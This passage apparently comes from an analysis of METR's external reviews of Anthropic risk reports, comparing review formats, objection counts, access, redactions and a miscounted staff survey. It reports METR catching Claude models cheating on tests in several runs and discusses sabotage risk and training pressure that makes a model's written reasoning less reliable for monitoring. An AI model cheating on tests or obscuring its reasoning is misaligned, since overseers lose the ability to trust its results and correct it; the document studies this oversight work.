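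METR published the next two, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) in March and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. Both sabotage reviews dealt with the risk that a model acts against people's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. The May review dealt with the risk that AI takes over research in dangerous fields.

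| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | One section of a wider risk report, on automated research |
| Length | 22 pages | 25 pages | 13 pages |
| Days from official start to publication | 69 | 29 | 63 |
| Private material | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, staff interviews | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, staff survey questions, details of follow-up with respondents, signs of faster research |
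| Objections at first | 17 minor, 6 significant | 15 minor, 8 significant | 4 minor, 5 significant |
| Objections after Anthropic's changes | 9 minor, 3 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |

The objections alone in METR's March review ran to about nine pages, and most quoted a passage and explained what was wrong with it. Reviewers in the Elsevier pilot, who also answered prose questions, typically wrote about 20 words per answer. But METR's staff review risk reports as part of their job and knew the public would read the result, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the questions themselves.

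Longer reviews did not produce more objections either. The March review was the fastest, yet it began with 23 objections, as many as the October review, which took more than twice as long. The May review took about twice as long as the March one but began with only nine, probably in large part because it covered a single section. In March METR sent Anthropic a first draft after two weeks, and in the later review it had an itemised list of disagreements after 19 days. Much of the remaining time went on exchanges with Anthropic and on revision. The reviews give dates but not hours worked, so nobody can compare the effort with the four person-months that Barrett's team spent.

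Only the March review met the policy's 30-day target. That target may become harder to meet, because the August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide a report among several reviewers by expertise. METR had already left parts of the February report unreviewed, including the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

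### Ratings beside the prose

METR went beyond answering the four topics in turn. It broke each risk report into its main claims (16 in October, 15 in March and five in May) and rated each claim for adequacy of information, analytical rigor and how far METR agreed with it. It then listed its objections and labelled each by severity. A minor objection is very unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion, a significant one creates real uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one is likely to change the key conclusion. This added the question that Anthropic's list leaves out.

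METR has not used the critical label in any of the three reviews, and in May this gave a misleading impression. METR (2026) wrote in its summary of the original version that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. But by then the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field, and METR had its own test results. It therefore agreed with the conclusion, so by its own definition no flaw in the argument was critical.

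The ratings show "Agree" next to the main claim, along with a note of significant issues. The finding that the argument fails appears only in the prose, though it matters most to a safety case reviewer. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classified some issues as critical. The ratings could show that the argument fails if the form asked separately whether the conclusion is true and whether the document establishes it.

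METR also approved some pathways without giving reasons. In March it gave the top rating on all three scales to five of the eight pathways by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and its list of objections to specific pathways has nothing on those five. Like Hicks's bare recommendation to the Royal Society, these approvals don't let a reader tell a thorough check from a quick one, but they do show that METR considered each pathway and had no serious complaint.

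### Objections that the topics did not prompt

The four headings are so broad that nearly every objection METR made fits under one of them, which makes it hard to identify anything outside the list. A better test is whether the list drew attention away from something important, and there is one plausible case of this.

The redaction questions cover text that Anthropic wrote and then removed, but they do not clearly cover evidence that Anthropic never put in the report. In March, METR noted that Anthropic had privately told it various things that the report did not reflect, and that it had not reviewed whether leaving them out was appropriate. In May, METR had no specific redactions to judge, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR again did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. A reviewer could raise such omissions under adequacy of information,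 a heading METR did use for other gaps. The narrow redaction questions may therefore have limited what METR assessed, much as a pruned fault tree does, but METR may equally have decided that the question was outside its job.

Other objections went beyond what Anthropic had written. In March METR cited its own tests, in which it had caught Claude Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in five, though it cautioned that the test set-up and the checks for cheating differed between the two models. It also pointed out that the argument for applying the report to future models assumes that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic had not stated.

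The March and May reviews both disclose that Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. This seems to conflict with the policy then in force, under which confidentiality is the only restriction on what reviewers publish. METR explains that the process was still a pilot and that it wants the company's future checks to cover only redactions. Anthropic does not seem to have used the veto. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to reveal less about training, and the May review had no redactions.

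### A missing survey answer

Anthropic's main evidence in the section that METR reviewed in May was a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three people said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five people again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

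METR had looked at the same survey in March. It objected that contacting those five might have pressured them, but accepted that all of them had changed their answers. For the later review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of the follow-up. It turned out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

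The lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could truthfully have written that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although 30% is far from "very low". Respondents also read in the survey's title and opening lines that it was meant to help rule a capability level in or out, and one table included questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might nudge people towards lower estimates.

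The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from all staff and had all said no from the start, up to about 17% of staff could have disagreed (at 17%, the chance that all 16 would say no is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%).

METR used the same headings in both reviews, but missed the miscounted answer in March and caught it in May. It also had more time in May and a much narrower subject, so access may not fully explain the difference. But even a careful rereading of the public report would not have revealed that somebody hadn't answered. About four of the nine objections in the original May review depended on seeing the survey questions or the details of the follow-up.

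The most far-reaching objections did not. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because AI could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before full automation, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's own policy counted dramatic acceleration towards the threshold, so a careful reader could have found this gap by comparing two public documents. METR also objected that Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for every other field without arguing that it would happen first.

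### A checklist for the developer

METR has also used fixed question lists to question developers. In its October 2025 review, it asked Anthropic to confirm or deny ten assumptions and briefly explain each answer. The assumptions covered whether anything about the model would make its test results especially misleading, and whether METR had all the information it needed. METR had earlier given OpenAI a similar "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that the answers raised METR's confidence in the test results.

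In one of its answers, Anthropic said that training put only negligible pressure on the reasoning its model writes out. Such pressure matters because it could make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

The fixed question raised the topic, but the first answer would have given false assurance if METR had accepted it. The error seems to have been honest, since Anthropic's staff had not known the full picture. A yes/no form would have left the error uncorrected. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but at the time of writing it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It has acknowledged that it had to take many claims on trust, and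 that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game the review.

### Reviewers who set their own questions

In the spring of 2026 METR also tried a more open-ended kind of assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from misaligned AI agents inside four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the companies themselves and did not have to follow the argument of any one company's risk report, so this kind of assessment can cover a danger that a developer has left out and can compare companies. It is slower to write and harder for a developer to answer point by point, because there is no shared list of claims.

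The deepest investigation so far came in November 2026. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers to answer a few questions of its own, mainly whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

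METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with the data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is the most serious criticism METR has made of a risk report's factual accuracy, and it came from the review with the most access, for which Anthropic set no topics.

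It also confirms the objection METR made in May. METR still did not think that AI could make the most important contributions to model training on its own, yet progress had roughly doubled in speed. The gap in the February argument was therefore real, at least for the models that followed. METR found the gap by reading, months before it had the data to measure how much the gap mattered.

At the other extreme, the nonprofit SaferAI scored AI companies against 65 set criteria in 2025. Such scoring needs little or no private access and makes companies easy to compare. But it would have missed the miscounted survey answer, which nobody had anticipated and which was not visible in the public report.

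### What Anthropic changed

METR's objections change the documents. Anthropic's revisions removed eight of the 23 objections in March, and METR expected them to remove two of the nine in May. The October counts of objections fell by about half, but some objections in the final version were new, so more than half of the original ones must have gone.

Most of the changes were modest. In May METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR's four remaining significant objections needed a new survey or a new argument, which it did not expect Anthropic to supply in the revision. In March, METR withdrew eight objections but gave only one of the 15 claims a better rating, according to its review of the revised report. METR lists the objections it withdrew without saying how Anthropic dealt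 with each one. Where METR had objected that a sentence lacked reasoning, Anthropic may have added the reasoning or deleted the sentence.

Decisions that a review changed are much harder to find. By the time the March review came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had been available to the public for weeks. METR (2026) would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use, which had passed without a major incident. The person deciding whether to release the model could not have had that evidence. Under its policy, Anthropic sends a risk report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the company's board and the Trust, though it says it may later require the review to be finished first.

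The pilot came closest to changing practice. METR had recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models.

The November investigation may have had more effect, but it is hard to tell. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It had also said publicly that its own analysis was coming. If Anthropic applies the threshold in the same way to its next risk report, heavy redactions will make an external review compulsory.

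### Access, time and form as rival explanations

"The more access reviewers have, the clearer a picture they can form," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The miscounted answer and the November findings both support his claim.

But reviewers with deeper access can publish less of what they see. In March, METR said that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. A reader of the November report therefore has to trust METR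 more than a reader of the March review did, just as METR had to trust Anthropic in 2025.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by what the access had revealed, which he found unsurprising because AI companies had been saying much the same in public. He thought that anyone who changed their mind a lot had misjudged the earlier evidence, including METR's own staff, who had not expected a substantial speed-up. But he conceded that an informed person looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had barely changed, and that the private results from unreleased models ruled this out.

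The reviewer's independence may matter as well. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also relies on for its research and engineering. A reviewer who needs continued access has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whatever format the review takes. The policy tries to limit this by excluding reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

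The latest arrangements give reviewers more access and time, and change the terms of publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto their reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, which could restrict them more than any list of headings, because an expert who notices a problem outside it may have neither the access nor the standing to pursue it.

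METR's access varied while its headings stayed the same, so its record can show that access matters but not how much the headings matter, or whether access matters more. The November investigation did drop the headings, but it also had far more access, a longer schedule and a different question, so the effect of dropping them can't be separated from the effects of the other changes. Nobody appears to have given the same risk report to similar reviewers with the same access and randomly assigned some of them to set topics and others to choose their own.
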